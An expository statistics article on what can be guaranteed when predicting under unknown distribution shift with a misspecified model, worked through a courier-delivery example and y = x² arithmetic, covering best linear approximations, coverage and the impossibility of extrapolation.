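# Prediction under unknown distribution shift when the true input-output relation is unspecified: what can be guaranteed

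## What is promised, and what is left unspecified?

Prediction under distribution shift means using data from one population to predict outcomes in another. For example, a hospital may fit a risk score to last year's patients and apply it to this year's, or a bank may score applicants from a region where it has never lent money. The textbook treatment assumes that the formula linking inputs to outputs is known except for a few numbers. In the harder version of the problem, nobody knows the formula, the predictor comes from a convenient family such as straight lines, and the second population may differ from the first in unspecified ways. Mathematicians can still prove results about the predictor's errors, but these results depend on what they assume instead of the formula.

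### The set-up

A courier firm wants to use the distance to an address (the input, X) to predict how many minutes a delivery will take (the output, Y). Its past deliveries are draws from the training distribution P, which determines how often each distance occurs and how delivery times vary at each distance. Its future deliveries are draws from the test distribution Q.

The regression function f* gives the true average output for each input, f*(x) = E[Y | X = x]. Here it is the average delivery time at each distance. It exists even if nobody can write down a formula for it. Individual delivery times vary around this average because of traffic lights and slow lifts, and no rule based on distance alone can predict this variation.

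A working model is a set of candidate prediction rules that the firm fixes in advance. "Five minutes plus three per kilometre" is a linear rule, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs with or without a constant, and the set of all such rules is a linear working model. The firm can use a working model without claiming that it contains f*. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) defend this practice in *Assumption Lean Regression* and explain why an analyst might keep a line that fits imperfectly: a theory may prescribe the form, the right inputs may be unavailable, and searching for a better-fitting model can invalidate the statistics computed afterwards. The working model is misspecified when no rule in it equals f*. For example, if the vans join a ring road after 6 km, average times rise more slowly with distance beyond that point, so no straight line matches them exactly.

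To compare guarantees numerically, we use a smaller case that allows exact arithmetic. The output is the square of the input, without noise, and the training inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The working model is the set of straight lines.

The risk of a rule g is its expected squared prediction error under a stated distribution:

$$R_Q(g) = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(Y - g(X))^2\big].$$

A rule that is always five minutes off has risk 25. A rule's risk generally differs between P and Q. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) instead measure a rule's squared distance from f*, which leaves out the noise, so their figures are smaller than the risk by exactly the noise variance.

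Excess risk is the risk of a rule minus the lowest risk attainable inside the working model. If the firm's rule has risk 30 and the best straight line has risk 28, the excess is 2. Both risks must be computed under the same distribution, because the best line for P need not be the best line for Q. Excess risk can also be negative, because a method that is allowed to return a curve can have lower risk than every line (Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy, 2021, *Distribution-Free Robust Linear Regression*).

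Some guarantees apply to a set of possible outputs, called a prediction set, instead of a single number. The set's coverage is the probability that it contains the true output. For delivery times, the set "between 10 and 30 minutes" has 90% coverage if nine in ten deliveries arrive within that range.

The remaining terms describe which test distributions Q are possible. The support is the region of inputs in which training data can occur. Formally, a point belongs to the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability (Chen and Xia, 2026, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*). If a firm has never delivered beyond 10 km, an address at 15 km is outside the support. The density ratio bound C is the largest factor by which any input is more common under Q than under P. If 8 km trips go from half of all orders to all of them, C is 2. Worst-case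 risk is the highest risk over a stated set of test distributions, such as every possible mix of short and long trips.

### How the test population can differ

In the mildest case, called covariate shift, only the inputs change. The firm wins customers in the outer districts, so long trips become common, but a trip of a given length takes as long as before. Amortila and colleagues use a weaker definition, which requires only that the average output at each input stay the same. That is enough to bound the distance from f*. Statements about coverage require the whole distribution of outputs at each input to stay the same, because a wider scatter around the same average pushes more outcomes out of an interval. Below, "covariate shift" means the stronger condition unless a result needs less.

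The relation itself can also change. If roadworks close a bridge, trips of 2 km might take four times as long. The relation can change even when the roads stay the same. Suppose the firm used to make its long trips at night, when streets are empty, and never recorded the hour. If it starts making long trips by day, the average time at 8 km rises, because distance had been correlated with the hour, an unrecorded cause of trip time. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) allows for this by assuming that a change in how the inputs arise does not affect how the output depends on all its causes, but may affect how it depends on the measured inputs.

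P does not determine the average output for inputs outside the training support. One can replace f* beyond 10 km with any function without altering P, because P gives that region probability zero. Theories that measure how far the relation has moved usually average the gap between the old and new relations over the test inputs. Chen and Xia point out that this average can take any value once some of those inputs lie outside the training support. They instead pair test inputs with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compare outputs across each pair. This gives a definite number, but it measures something somewhat different, because where f* is steep the paired outputs differ even if the relation has not changed.

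Suppose the firm now has next month's addresses but no delivery times. Such data, inputs without outputs, are called unlabelled. A long enough list shows that long trips have become common and that some addresses lie beyond 10 km, but it cannot show the roadworks. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for classifiers, where the output is one of several classes. The paper constructs two test populations that have the same training data and test inputs and differ only in the class of the inputs in one region. Any method that uses no test labels must behave identically on both, however many inputs it is given.

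So unlabelled data can reveal that the distribution of inputs changed, but not that the relation from input to output stayed the same. Covariate shift is therefore an assumption even when the distribution of test inputs is known exactly. More generally, *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states that meaningful prediction of the test labels is not feasible without any assumption on the nature of the shift. A common alternative to covariate shift is label shift, in which the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The relation from input to output then changes, but a statistician can work out how from the new frequencies.

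### Four promises

Most users want low absolute error, guaranteed by a bound on the risk under Q itself. The courier's customer cares whether the van comes when the firm said it would, not how well another straight line would have predicted its arrival.

Learning theory more often delivers a relative promise: error close to that of the best rule in the working model. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, separates the two with an identity that holds for any rule ĝ and any working model F:

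$$R(\hat g) = \min_{h \in F} R(h) + \Big(R(\hat g) - \min_{h \in F} R(h)\Big).$$

The relative promise controls only the bracketed term, the excess risk. The first term depends on how well the working model suits the world, and more data will not lower it. Sterkenburg cautions that such guarantees concern the procedure before anyone draws the sample. They imply that the method will probably pick a good rule, but strictly they imply nothing about the particular rule it picked.

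Coverage is a different type of promise, namely that a set contains the output with a stated probability. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), the user chooses a tolerable error rate α, say 10%. The method then uses the first n observations to build a set of outputs for the next input that contains the true output with probability at least 1 − α. This promise holds even with a bad predictor, but the set becomes larger, possibly infinite. Coverage alone is therefore easy to achieve. As Han and colleagues remark, a rule that always returns every possible label has perfect coverage without seeing any test labels. The usefulness of the promise depends on the width of the set. The probability is also an average over all test cases, so the set may regularly miss the true output for a rare kind of delivery and still meet its target.

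The last promise is a bound on worst-case risk, the largest expected error over a set of shifts that the user has to specify. The bound is not guaranteed if the true distribution Q falls outside that set.

One of these promises can easily hold while another fails. Suppose the courier firm has only two addresses. Half of the training orders come from 2 km away and always take 10 minutes, and half come from 8 km away and always take 30. The firm quotes everyone the same time, so its working model contains only constants. It quotes 20 minutes and announces an interval of 10 to 30 minutes. Let the absolute promise be a risk of at most 25, the relative promise an excess risk of at most 1, the coverage promise 90%, and the cap a risk of at most 100 for every mix of near and far orders with trip times unchanged.

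| Test population | Risk of quoting 20 | Lowest risk of any single figure | Coverage of 10–30 | Promises that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 100 | 100 | 100% | relative, coverage, cap |
| Near orders only | 100 | 0 | 100% | coverage, cap |
| Same mix, but near trips now take 40 minutes | 250 | 25 | 50% | none (the cap does not apply) |

In the first row, the firm does as well as its working model allows but is still 10 minutes off every time. In the second, its quote and typical error are the same, but the relative promise fails because 10 minutes is now the best single figure. A relative promise proved for P therefore does not automatically carry over to Q. The absolute promise can also hold while the relative one fails. If the firm had quoted 14 minutes and served only near addresses, its risk would be 16, within the limit of 25, but its excess risk would also be 16.

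### From model-free to model-based

A guarantee is model-free if it assumes nothing about the form of f*, and model-based if it holds only when a stated form or causal structure is right. Barber explains the appeal of model-free guarantees in *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction*. An analyst who relies on a method that is valid under certain assumptions can test those assumptions, but the test may detect violations only under further assumptions. A distribution-free guarantee stops this regress early because it holds for every data distribution in a very broad class.

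Model-free guarantees still rest on assumptions. The basic coverage guarantee in Angelopoulos and colleagues needs no smoothness, no formula and no accurate predictor, but it does need the training and test cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but adding a test case from a different Q generally breaks this condition. Mourtada and colleagues assume nothing about the inputs, but they still need a limit on the average squared output at each input, and their guarantee is also for test cases from P. "Model-free" describes what a result assumes about f*, not what it assumes about the shift. Even a strongly model-free theorem can therefore require that there be no shift at all, which is about the strongest requirement possible for this problem.

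Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the philosophical background. No method that takes only data as input can succeed in every possible situation. Many standard methods, however, also take a model that somebody supplies, and one can reasonably expect such a method to do as well as possible relative to that model. This justifies using the method, but only relative to the model, which comes from outside the data.

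Under distribution shift, that outside contribution could be one of several things, including a limit on the shift. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), coverage still holds when the input distribution changes if the analyst knows how much more or less common each input has become, or can estimate this well from plentiful unlabelled test data. f* can be any relation, as long as it doesn't change between training and test.

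Another assumption is that the working model is close to the truth. Amortila and colleagues assume that some rule in the working model lies within a small distance ε of f* at every input. Closeness on average over the training inputs would not be enough, because a rule can be accurate on average and still be poor where the test inputs are concentrated. They also assume a finite bound C on the density ratio, which rules out test inputs in regions where training data never occur. The closeness assumption puts little restriction on the shape of f*, but it still restricts f*, which moves the result some way toward the model-based end.

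Later feedback can replace either kind of assumption. If the firm records delivery times after the change, it can correct its intervals without a theory of what changed. Han and colleagues consider an audit that must locate the correct cut-off for each of a classifier's K classes to within a tolerance ε, at a fixed level of confidence. The number of test labels needed per class grows like (log K)/ε², so halving the tolerance quadruples it.

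Causal structure is at the model-based end. Christiansen and colleagues describe the training population by a system of equations in which each variable depends on its causes, and they obtain the possible test populations by replacing some of the equations. These populations can be very far from P. If they stay within the training support, then for suitable replacements it is enough that the data determine the causal function there. If they leave it, the analyst needs a further assumption that fixes the function outside the support from its values inside. One such assumption they study is that the function continues as a straight line beyond the edge of the data. Training data cannot check this assumption, because it concerns a region with no observations.

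## What does a linear model estimate when the truth is not linear?

Suppose the courier firm fits a straight line to its records by least squares, choosing the line with the smallest average squared error. As the number of records grows, the fitted line approaches the line with the lowest risk under P, whether or not average delivery times follow a straight line. Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Models as Approximations I*, treat this line, the best linear approximation to f* under P, as what least squares estimates. The line's slope and constant are features of the population, like a mean or a median, so they are well defined even when the working model is wrong.

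### The best linear approximation

Let X be the column of inputs with a 1 at the top for the constant, and let β be the column of coefficients, so that β′X is the prediction. The best linear approximation has coefficients

$$\beta(P) = \arg\min_{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y-\beta'X)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_P[XX']^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_P[XY] = \mathbb{E}_P[XX']^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_P[X f^*(X)].$$

Setting the derivative of the expected squared error to zero gives one equation per coefficient, and the second expression is their solution. The last expression replaces Y with f*(X), which doesn't change the result because the deviations of Y from f*(X) average to zero at each input. The best line for predicting individual delivery times is therefore also the line closest to the curve of average times. With one input, the slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, and the constant makes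 the line pass through the point whose coordinates are the means of X and Y.

The formula requires only that the inputs and the output have finite average squares and that no input is an exact weighted sum of the others. If one were, many sets of coefficients would give the same predictions. The formula does not require f* to be linear or the noise to have constant size.

Every output then splits into three parts:

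$$Y = \beta'X + \eta(X) + \varepsilon, \qquad \eta(X) = f^*(X)-\beta'X, \qquad \varepsilon = Y - f^*(X).$$

Buja and colleagues call η the nonlinearity and ε the noise. It follows from their definitions that, for any data, both average zero under P and are uncorrelated with every input. The risk of the best line is therefore the average of η² plus the average of ε². For the courier, η comes from the ring road, which bends the curve of average times, and ε comes from traffic and slow lifts. The line's quotes may be too short for trips of around 6 km and too long for very short and very long ones, and these errors cancel only over the firm's usual mix of orders.

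### The running example on two ranges

The running example has no noise, so η accounts for the whole error. For inputs uniform on [0,1], the averages of x, x² and x³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The best line b₀ + b₁x has an error that averages zero, both on its own and after multiplication by x. This gives two equations:

$$b_0 + \tfrac12 b_1 = \tfrac13, \qquad \tfrac12 b_0 + \tfrac13 b_1 = \tfrac14.$$

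The solution is b₁ = 1 and b₀ = −1/6, so the best line is x − 1/6. It predicts 1/6 too little at both ends of the range and 1/12 too much in the middle. Its risk is

$$\int_0^1 \big(x^2 - x + \tfrac16\big)^2 dx = \tfrac{1}{180},$$

which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.075.

Now someone uses the same line for inputs uniform on [1,2]. The output is still the square of the input. Writing x = 1 + u turns the error into u² + u + 1/6, with u between 0 and 1, and the risk becomes

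$$\int_0^1 \big(u^2 + u + \tfrac16\big)^2 du = \tfrac15+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac19+\tfrac16+\tfrac1{36} = \tfrac{241}{180}.$$

That is 241 times the training risk. The line is too low everywhere on the new range, by 1 on average and by 13/6 at x = 2, so the errors no longer cancel.

A line can fit x² as well on [1,2] as on [0,1]. On [1,2] the averages of x, x² and x³ are 3/2, 7/3 and 15/4, so the same two equations give the line 3x − 13/6, whose risk is again 1/180. The risk is the same because, with x = 1 + u, x² equals 1 + 2u + u². The part 1 + 2u is already a line, so the fitted line has to approximate only u² for u in [0,1], as before. Of the 241/180, only 1/180 is therefore unavoidable with a line. The other 240/180, or 4/3, is excess risk from using the line fitted on [0,1].

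The table adds two further test populations. In one, inputs stay within [0,1] but have density 2x, so larger inputs are more common and the density ratio bound C is 2. In the other, inputs are uniform on [0,2].

| Test inputs | Best line there | Its risk | Risk of x − 1/6 | Excess risk of x − 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0,1] | x − 1/6 | 1/180 | 1/180 | 0 |
| Density 2x on [0,1] | 6x/5 − 3/10 | 1/300 | 1/180 | 1/450 |
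| Uniform on [0,2] | 2x − 2/3 | 4/45 | 121/180 | 7/12 |
| Uniform on [1,2] | 3x − 13/6 | 1/180 | 241/180 | 4/3 |

In the second row, the best line changes even though every test input lies within the training range. The old line's risk happens to stay at 1/180, but another line now has lower risk. The loss from keeping the old line is tiny compared with the loss on [1,2]. The section "How much does a nearly correct model lose when the inputs shift?" covers how large this loss can get under a finite C.

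The least-squares slope is a weighted average of the slopes of the lines joining each pair of data points, with more weight on pairs whose inputs are further apart. For y = x², the slope of the line joining two points is the sum of their inputs. Two inputs from [0,1] add up to 1 on average, and two from [1,2] add up to 3, which matches the least-squares slopes of 1 and 3. Buja and colleagues recommend interpretations of this kind because, when the model is misspecified, a slope no longer gives the change in average output per unit of input at every point.

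Adding inputs makes the coefficients harder to interpret. Suppose the firm adds the hour of day to its model. According to *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (2025), the coefficient on distance is then a weighted average of the distance slopes within each hour, plus a bias term caused by misspecification. The bias disappears if the model has a separate constant for every hour. More generally, a clean interpretation depends more on the inputs being linearly related to each other than on the hour having a linear effect on delivery time.

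### Good specification as independence from the inputs

*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the article, contains a proposition that, for a fixed f*, the coefficients of the best linear approximation depend on the distribution of inputs if and only if f* is nonlinear.

If f* is a line, that line has η = 0 everywhere, so it is best wherever the inputs fall. If f* bends anywhere, the best line depends on which inputs occur. As the 2019 version puts it, when models are approximations, "it matters where the approximation is made". For example, in a population where only two inputs ever occur, the best line passes through both points of the curve, so different pairs of inputs give different lines when f* bends.

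Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) turn this proposition into a definition in *Models as Approximations — Part II*. For a given relation between inputs and outputs, a quantity computed from a regression is well specified if it has the same value under every input distribution for which it can be computed. Least-squares coefficients are well specified exactly when f* is linear, which agrees with the definition of misspecification used so far. The definition also applies to other quantities. For example, the firm's overall average delivery time is well specified only if trips of every length take equally long on average. The definition restricts only what affects the quantity's value, so the slope can be well specified even if the scatter in delivery times grows with distance. Buja and colleagues add that good specification is an ideal, and that real data show only degrees of misspecification.

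The definition suggests checking the model by refitting the line with weights that depend only on each observation's inputs. The weights change the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of outputs at each input, so a well-specified coefficient should change only through sampling error. In the running example, weights proportional to x turn the uniform distribution into the density 2x, and the slope rises from 1 to 1.2. If the coefficients change by more than sampling error can explain, the working model is wrong, but it may still be wrong in a way that these weights do not reveal if they don't.

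Buja and colleagues apply the check to counts of homeless people in 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. They move a bell-shaped weight along the range of each input and refit the model at each position. The coefficient on the percentage of minority residents is negative when the weight is centered on tracts with few such residents and positive when it is centered on tracts with many. The ordinary unweighted coefficient is 0.123 (standard error about 0.165), so an analyst who looked only at that estimate would probably conclude that this input hardly matters.

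The same idea applies to a single prediction. *Models as Approximations—Rejoinder* (Buja, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2019) notes that a prediction that changes a lot under reweighting may be an extrapolation. In the running example, reweighting changes the prediction from 0.533 to 0.540 at x = 0.7, and from 1.83 to 2.10 at x = 2. The larger change correctly warns of extrapolation at x = 2, but it is much smaller than the prediction error, since the true output there is 4.

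Someone who cares about the test population may prefer to define the target there. For spatial data, *Smooth Sailing* (2025) defines its coefficients by the best linear approximation over the locations where the response is missing. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) uses the best linear approximation under the test inputs, and *Bias-Aware External-Model-Assisted Inference in High-Dimensional Regression* (Zhang, Ye and Li, 2026) uses the one for the population of interest. This is the right target, but β(Q) depends on f* at the test inputs. Under covariate shift, reweighted training data can supply those values only inside the training support.

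### Coefficients that differ between studies

Suppose two teams use the same variables and the same method to study the running example, y = x², one on [0,1] and the other on [1,2]. The first reports that the output rises by 1 per unit of input, and the second reports that it rises by 3. Both are right about their own population. The relation is the same in both studies, but a reader who compares the reports might conclude that it changed.

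Berk and colleagues give an example in which income depends on education through the same curve for men and women, but the two groups differ in how much education they have. An analyst who fits a straight line to each group may find different slopes and conclude that education affects income differently for men and women, even though the difference in slopes comes entirely from the distribution of education. The same problem can also arise in randomised trials. A subsidy for higher education may seem to have different effects in two places merely because people there start from different levels of education.

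Two populations can also have equal coefficients but different relations. If the output in a second population were exactly x − 1/6 on [0,1], least squares would give the same line as for x², although the two relations agree at only two points. Checking whether the relation changed requires comparing outputs at similar inputs, or reweighting one study so that its inputs resemble the other's. Both methods work only where the studies' inputs overlap, and even then they are hard to use with many inputs. Buja and colleagues consider the effect of input differences between studies practically impossible to diagnose when the studies report only separate summaries of each input.

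Sampling variation also makes coefficients differ, and misspecification adds to it. Without noise, every sample gives the same fit if the truth is a line, but if the truth is a curve, the fit depends on which inputs the sample contains. In the running example, a sample with inputs 0.1 and 0.3 gives a slope of 0.4, and one with inputs 0.7 and 0.9 gives a slope of 1.6. Like variation from noise, this variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. For large n, the standard deviation of the slope is about √(11/105)/√n, which is 0.032 for n = 100. The textbook formula, which treats η as noise of constant variance, gives 0.026, about 20% too low.

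The sandwich formula of the econometrician Halbert White avoids this mistake in large samples because it uses the size of the errors at each input instead of one overall figure. The correction can raise or lower a standard error. In the Los Angeles data, it raises the standard error for the percentage of vacant properties from 0.90 to 1.36 and lowers the one for median income from 0.19 to 0.11. An analyst who wants to know whether two slopes differ should therefore use the sandwich formula first, and only then ask whether a difference in inputs could explain any remaining gap.

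### Can data show that the working model is wrong?

Some statisticians would rather not estimate the best linear approximation to a relation that is not linear. Buja and colleagues report that Davison and co-authors, who discussed their articles, object to giving up the established practice of checking a model, improving it and then trusting it. Buja and colleagues reply that an analyst may have registered the analysis in advance, or may have to fit too many models to check each one. They also doubt that checking is reliable. They cite a result by Mammen which implies, roughly, that in models with many inputs the residuals look the way the working model assumes, whatever the true errors are like, so a wrong model can pass its diagnostics.

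Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, ask what can be proved about this with no assumptions on P beyond independent draws. Their question concerns the lowest risk in the working model F,

$$R_P(\mathcal F) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal F} R_P(f),$$

and they count all the rules in F as wrong if this number is above zero. For squared error, the number contains the noise as well as the nonlinearity. If the courier's best line has risk 28, all 28 could come from traffic, with f* exactly linear. A positive lower bound therefore proves misspecification only when there is no noise, as in the running example. With noise, it proves that no rule in F predicts perfectly, which is less interesting.

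An upper bound on R_P(F) is easier to obtain than a lower bound. The analyst fits a rule on one part of the data and uses its error on the rest to bound its risk from above. This bound also applies to R_P(F), because the best rule in F has a risk no higher than the fitted rule's. A lower bound has to hold for every rule in F, including those that nobody has tried. Barber points out in *Evaluating algorithms and model classes* that if the held-out error is large, the working model may be poor, or the fitting method may have missed a good rule in it.

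The simplest lower bound on R_P(F) uses the smallest training error, which is the lowest average loss that any rule in F achieves on the n observations. Its expected value is at most R_P(F), because the best rule for the sample does at least as well on that sample as the best rule for the population. In a particular sample the smallest training error may well be higher than R_P(F), but by Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/α times its mean with probability at most α. So α times the smallest training error is at most R_P(F) with probability at least 1 − α, for every P.

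Three observations are enough to use this bound in the running example. At inputs 0, 0.5 and 1 the outputs are 0, 0.25 and 1, and the best-fitting line has an average squared error of 1/72 on these points. This is more than the true value of 1/180, which is why the factor α is needed. With α = 0.1 the bound is 1/720. Because this is positive, we can conclude at the 90% level that no straight line fits the true relation perfectly.

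The bound is loose, and more data do not tighten it: with a million observations it would still be only a tenth of the training error. If the loss can never exceed a known limit B, Barber gives a better one, (1 − Δ) times the smallest training error, where Δ solves

$$-\Delta - \log(1-\Delta) = \frac{B\,\log(1/\alpha)}{n \times \text{smallest training error}}.$$

In the running example, we now consider only lines whose squared error cannot exceed 2, and again set α = 0.1. With 100,000 observations and a training error of 1/180, Δ is about 0.12, so the bound is 88% of the training error.

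### What happens when the model fits the data perfectly

Both bounds are zero if some rule in F fits the training data exactly, as very flexible models often do. One might hope for a cleverer bound that stays positive. Müller and colleagues prove a limit on all such attempts. Take any lower bound L̂, computed from n observations, that is valid for every P at level α. Now imagine extending the sample to N observations. Then

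$$\Pr\Big\{\hat L > \text{smallest training error on the } N \text{ observations}\Big\} \le \alpha + \frac{n^2}{2N}.$$

The proof treats the N observations as a population. The bound must hold for this population too, where the lowest risk in F is the smallest training error on the N observations. So if n observations are drawn from it with replacement, L̂ exceeds that error with probability at most α. The actual sample resembles a draw without replacement. The two sampling methods differ noticeably only if some observation is drawn twice, and the term n²/(2N) bounds the effect of such repeats.

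How useful a valid lower bound can be depends on the interpolation capacity of F, which is the largest sample that F can fit exactly. Suppose n = 100, α = 0.1, and F can fit 100,000 observations exactly. Its training error on them is zero, so a valid lower bound can be positive with probability at most 0.1 + 0.05. This is hardly better than ignoring the data, since a bound that is infinite with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise is also valid. In general, a capacity far above n² makes every valid lower bound nearly useless. If the capacity is below n, the training error is positive and the simple bound works.

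Between n and n², the answer depends on the kind of model. Rules that take at most m different values can fit 100 observations exactly once m reaches 100. Yet for continuous data, Barber reports a valid bound that is always positive as long as m is below n(n − 1)/(2 log(1/α)), which is about 2,150 here. As in the birthday problem, if such a rule were perfect, the output could take at most m values, and 100 draws would probably include a repeat. A sample with no repeats is therefore evidence that no such rule is perfect, even though one of them fits the sample exactly.

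Linear rules offer no such trick. With d inputs, no constant and continuous data, their interpolation capacity is d. As soon as there are more observations than inputs, the training error is positive and gives a useful bound. When d is much larger than n, no useful bound exists. For jointly Gaussian data, a valid lower bound is positive with probability at most

$$\alpha + \frac12\sqrt{\frac{n}{d-n-1}}.$$

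With 100 observations, 10,000 inputs and α = 0.1, this is 15%. The general theorem allows 60% here, so for linear rules the obstacle appears well below n². An analyst with a few inputs and many records can thus learn a good deal about the best line's risk without assumptions. But if there are thousands of genetic markers and only a hundred patients, the analyst can't tell from the data alone whether the linear model is perfect or useless. Held-out patients still give a valid estimate of the fitted rule's own risk under P.

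### A check covers only the range of the data

All these results concern the population that supplied the observations. Buja and colleagues observe that a model looks better specified over a narrow range, because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. For y = x² and inputs uniform on an interval of width w, the best line has risk w⁴/180. Cutting the width from 1 to 0.1 leaves the curvature unchanged but divides the risk by 10,000, so the typical error is only 0.0007. If the outputs had noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise variance would be 4,500 times the squared error from the curve, and a sample of ordinary size would show no sign of misspecification.

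A model that fails a check can still predict well on the test population. For example, the line x − 1/6 crosses the curve x² near x = 0.21 and x = 0.79. If all the test inputs lay at those crossings, this wrong model would predict perfectly.

A linear model is more dangerous when it passes every check on the training data. Suppose the output equals x for inputs up to 1 and x² for inputs above 1. On [0,1] the line y = x has no error, so it correctly passes every check on training data from that interval. On [1,2] the same line has a risk of 31/30, which no number of observations from [0,1] could reveal.

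## What cannot be promised, and what is the least assumption that helps outside the training range?

No method can guarantee a small error outside the range of its training data without an assumption about that region, because the data don't determine how the input-output relation continues there. The proof uses two possible worlds that produce the same training data but different outputs for the same test inputs. A method that has only the training data, and perhaps the unlabelled test inputs, must make the same predictions in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one.

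### Two worlds with the same training data

In the first world the output is x² everywhere, as in the running example. In the second it is x² up to x = 1 and x² + K(x − 1)² above that, for some positive K. Since all training inputs lie in [0,1], the training data look the same in both worlds, whatever K is. At x = 2 the outputs are 4 and 4 + K. The errors of a prediction p in the two worlds add up to at least K:

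$$|p-4| + |4+K-p| \ge K,$$

so at least one of them is K/2 or more. With K = 100, every method is off by at least 50 in one of the worlds. Choosing the prediction at random doesn't help, because the same inequality holds for the average errors.

The relative promise fails too. On [1,2], the best line in the first world is 3x − 13/6, and the best line in the second adds K(x − 7/6) to it. The average squared gap between these lines is 7K²/36, and the excess risk of any line is its average squared distance from the best one. Every line therefore has an excess risk of at least 7K²/144 in one of the worlds.

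Requiring f* to be smooth doesn't exclude the second world. The two curves have the same value and the same slope at x = 1. If we replace (x − 1)² by exp(1 − 1/(x − 1)), all the curves' derivatives agree at x = 1, and the gap at x = 2 is still K. Assuming smoothness helps only if we also assume a numerical limit on how fast the curve can change.

It is reasonable to assign a low probability to values of K that seem far-fetched, such as K = 100. If K has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, then predicting 4 at x = 2 has an expected squared error of 9. But the training data are equally probable under every K, so we cannot use them to correct these probabilities, and the expected error is only as accurate as the probabilities we assumed.

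### Covariate shift is not enough

Both worlds satisfy covariate shift. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) ask what a learner needs besides covariate shift when it has labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs. They study two-class classifiers and two additional conditions. The first is that, for any two rules in the working model, the region where they disagree has about the same probability under P and Q. The second is that a single rule in the working model has low error under both P and Q.

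According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), a learner can predict well under covariate shift if the training and test inputs have similar distributions and a single rule predicts well on both. If only one of these conditions holds, the learner's error can exceed 1/2 with probability above 1/2, which is no better than tossing a coin. A learner without test labels can't check whether such a rule exists.

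Suppose the courier firm wants to predict whether a parcel arrives the same day. All its training parcels go to addresses 2 km away and arrive the same day. All test addresses are 8 km away. The working model contains two rules, "always the same day" and "the same day only up to 5 km". Whatever happens at 8 km, one of these rules is perfect in both populations, but the training data don't show which. The difficulty here is that the inputs are too different, even though a good common rule exists.

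In the opposite case, the training addresses are the odd house numbers on a long road and the test addresses are the even ones. Each rule in the working model is a cut-off somewhere along the road, so the rules can hardly tell the two populations apart. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no address occurs in both. But the van may serve the odd side in the morning and reach the even side only the next day, and then no cut-off is right for both sides.

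A finite density ratio bound C rules out both examples because it keeps the test inputs inside the training support, but the learner may still need a very large sample. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the required sample size can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how P and Q are related and with a small working model that contains a perfect rule for the test population.

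For example, suppose there are a million addresses, half of them "same day" and half "next day" with no pattern, and the test orders come from only one half. C is 2, and either "always same day" or "never same day" is a perfect rule for the test orders. To find out which, the firm has to find a test address that also occurs in its records. With 1,000 records and 1,000 test addresses, it can expect about one match. Ben-David and Urner show that in some settings most of the large sample can consist of unlabelled test inputs, which are usually easy to collect.

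Two common remedies don't solve the problem. The first is to reweight the training data so that their inputs resemble the test inputs. Ben-David and colleagues describe pairs of tasks that the learner cannot tell apart, where reweighting helps a lot in one task and does great harm in the other. The second, popular with deep networks, is to transform the inputs so that they have the same distribution in training and test, and then fit a rule with low training error. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample. This method also fails in the running example. Subtracting 1 from every test input in [1,2] makes the test inputs uniform on [0,1], matching the training inputs. A rule that is perfect in training then predicts 1 at x = 2, where the output is 4. Its risk on [1,2] is 13/3, more than three times the risk of the old line x − 1/6.

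### When hidden causes also move the inputs

Christiansen and colleagues allow the relation between measured inputs and outputs to change as well. In their model,

$$X = g(A) + h_2(H,\varepsilon_X), \qquad Y = f(X) + h_1(H,\varepsilon_Y).$$

In the courier example, X is the distance, Y is the delivery time and H is the unrecorded hour of the day. A is an outside cause of the distances, such as the advertising budget for the outer districts, and affects delivery times only through distance. The two ε terms are independent noise. The causal function f gives the contribution of distance itself. It generally differs from f* when the hour affects both distance and time, because f* then includes part of the hour's effect.

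An intervention replaces the equation for X or for A and leaves the equation for Y unchanged. Christiansen and colleagues fix a set of interventions and compare prediction functions by their worst-case risk over that set. They say the training distribution admits generalization if, for every tolerance, a single prediction function has a worst-case risk within that tolerance of the lowest attainable in each model that could have produced the training distribution. Two such models are enough to disprove this if, for some tolerance, no single function meets it in both.

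Their first negative result shows that the interventions need limits, even when f is a straight line and the training data reveal its slope β. Write the training model as

$$X = \gamma A + \varepsilon_X + H/\sigma, \qquad Y = \beta X + \varepsilon_Y + H/\sigma, \qquad H = \sigma\varepsilon_H.$$

Only the ratio H/σ = ε_H enters these equations, so the training data contain no information about σ. Suppose that at test time the hidden cause alone sets the inputs, so that X = H. Then Y = (β + 1/σ)X + ε_Y, and the best slope depends on the unknown σ. A slope b other than β has the error ((β − b)σ + 1)ε_H + ε_Y, which grows without bound as σ increases. The slope β avoids this unbounded error, but it is not the best slope for any value of σ.

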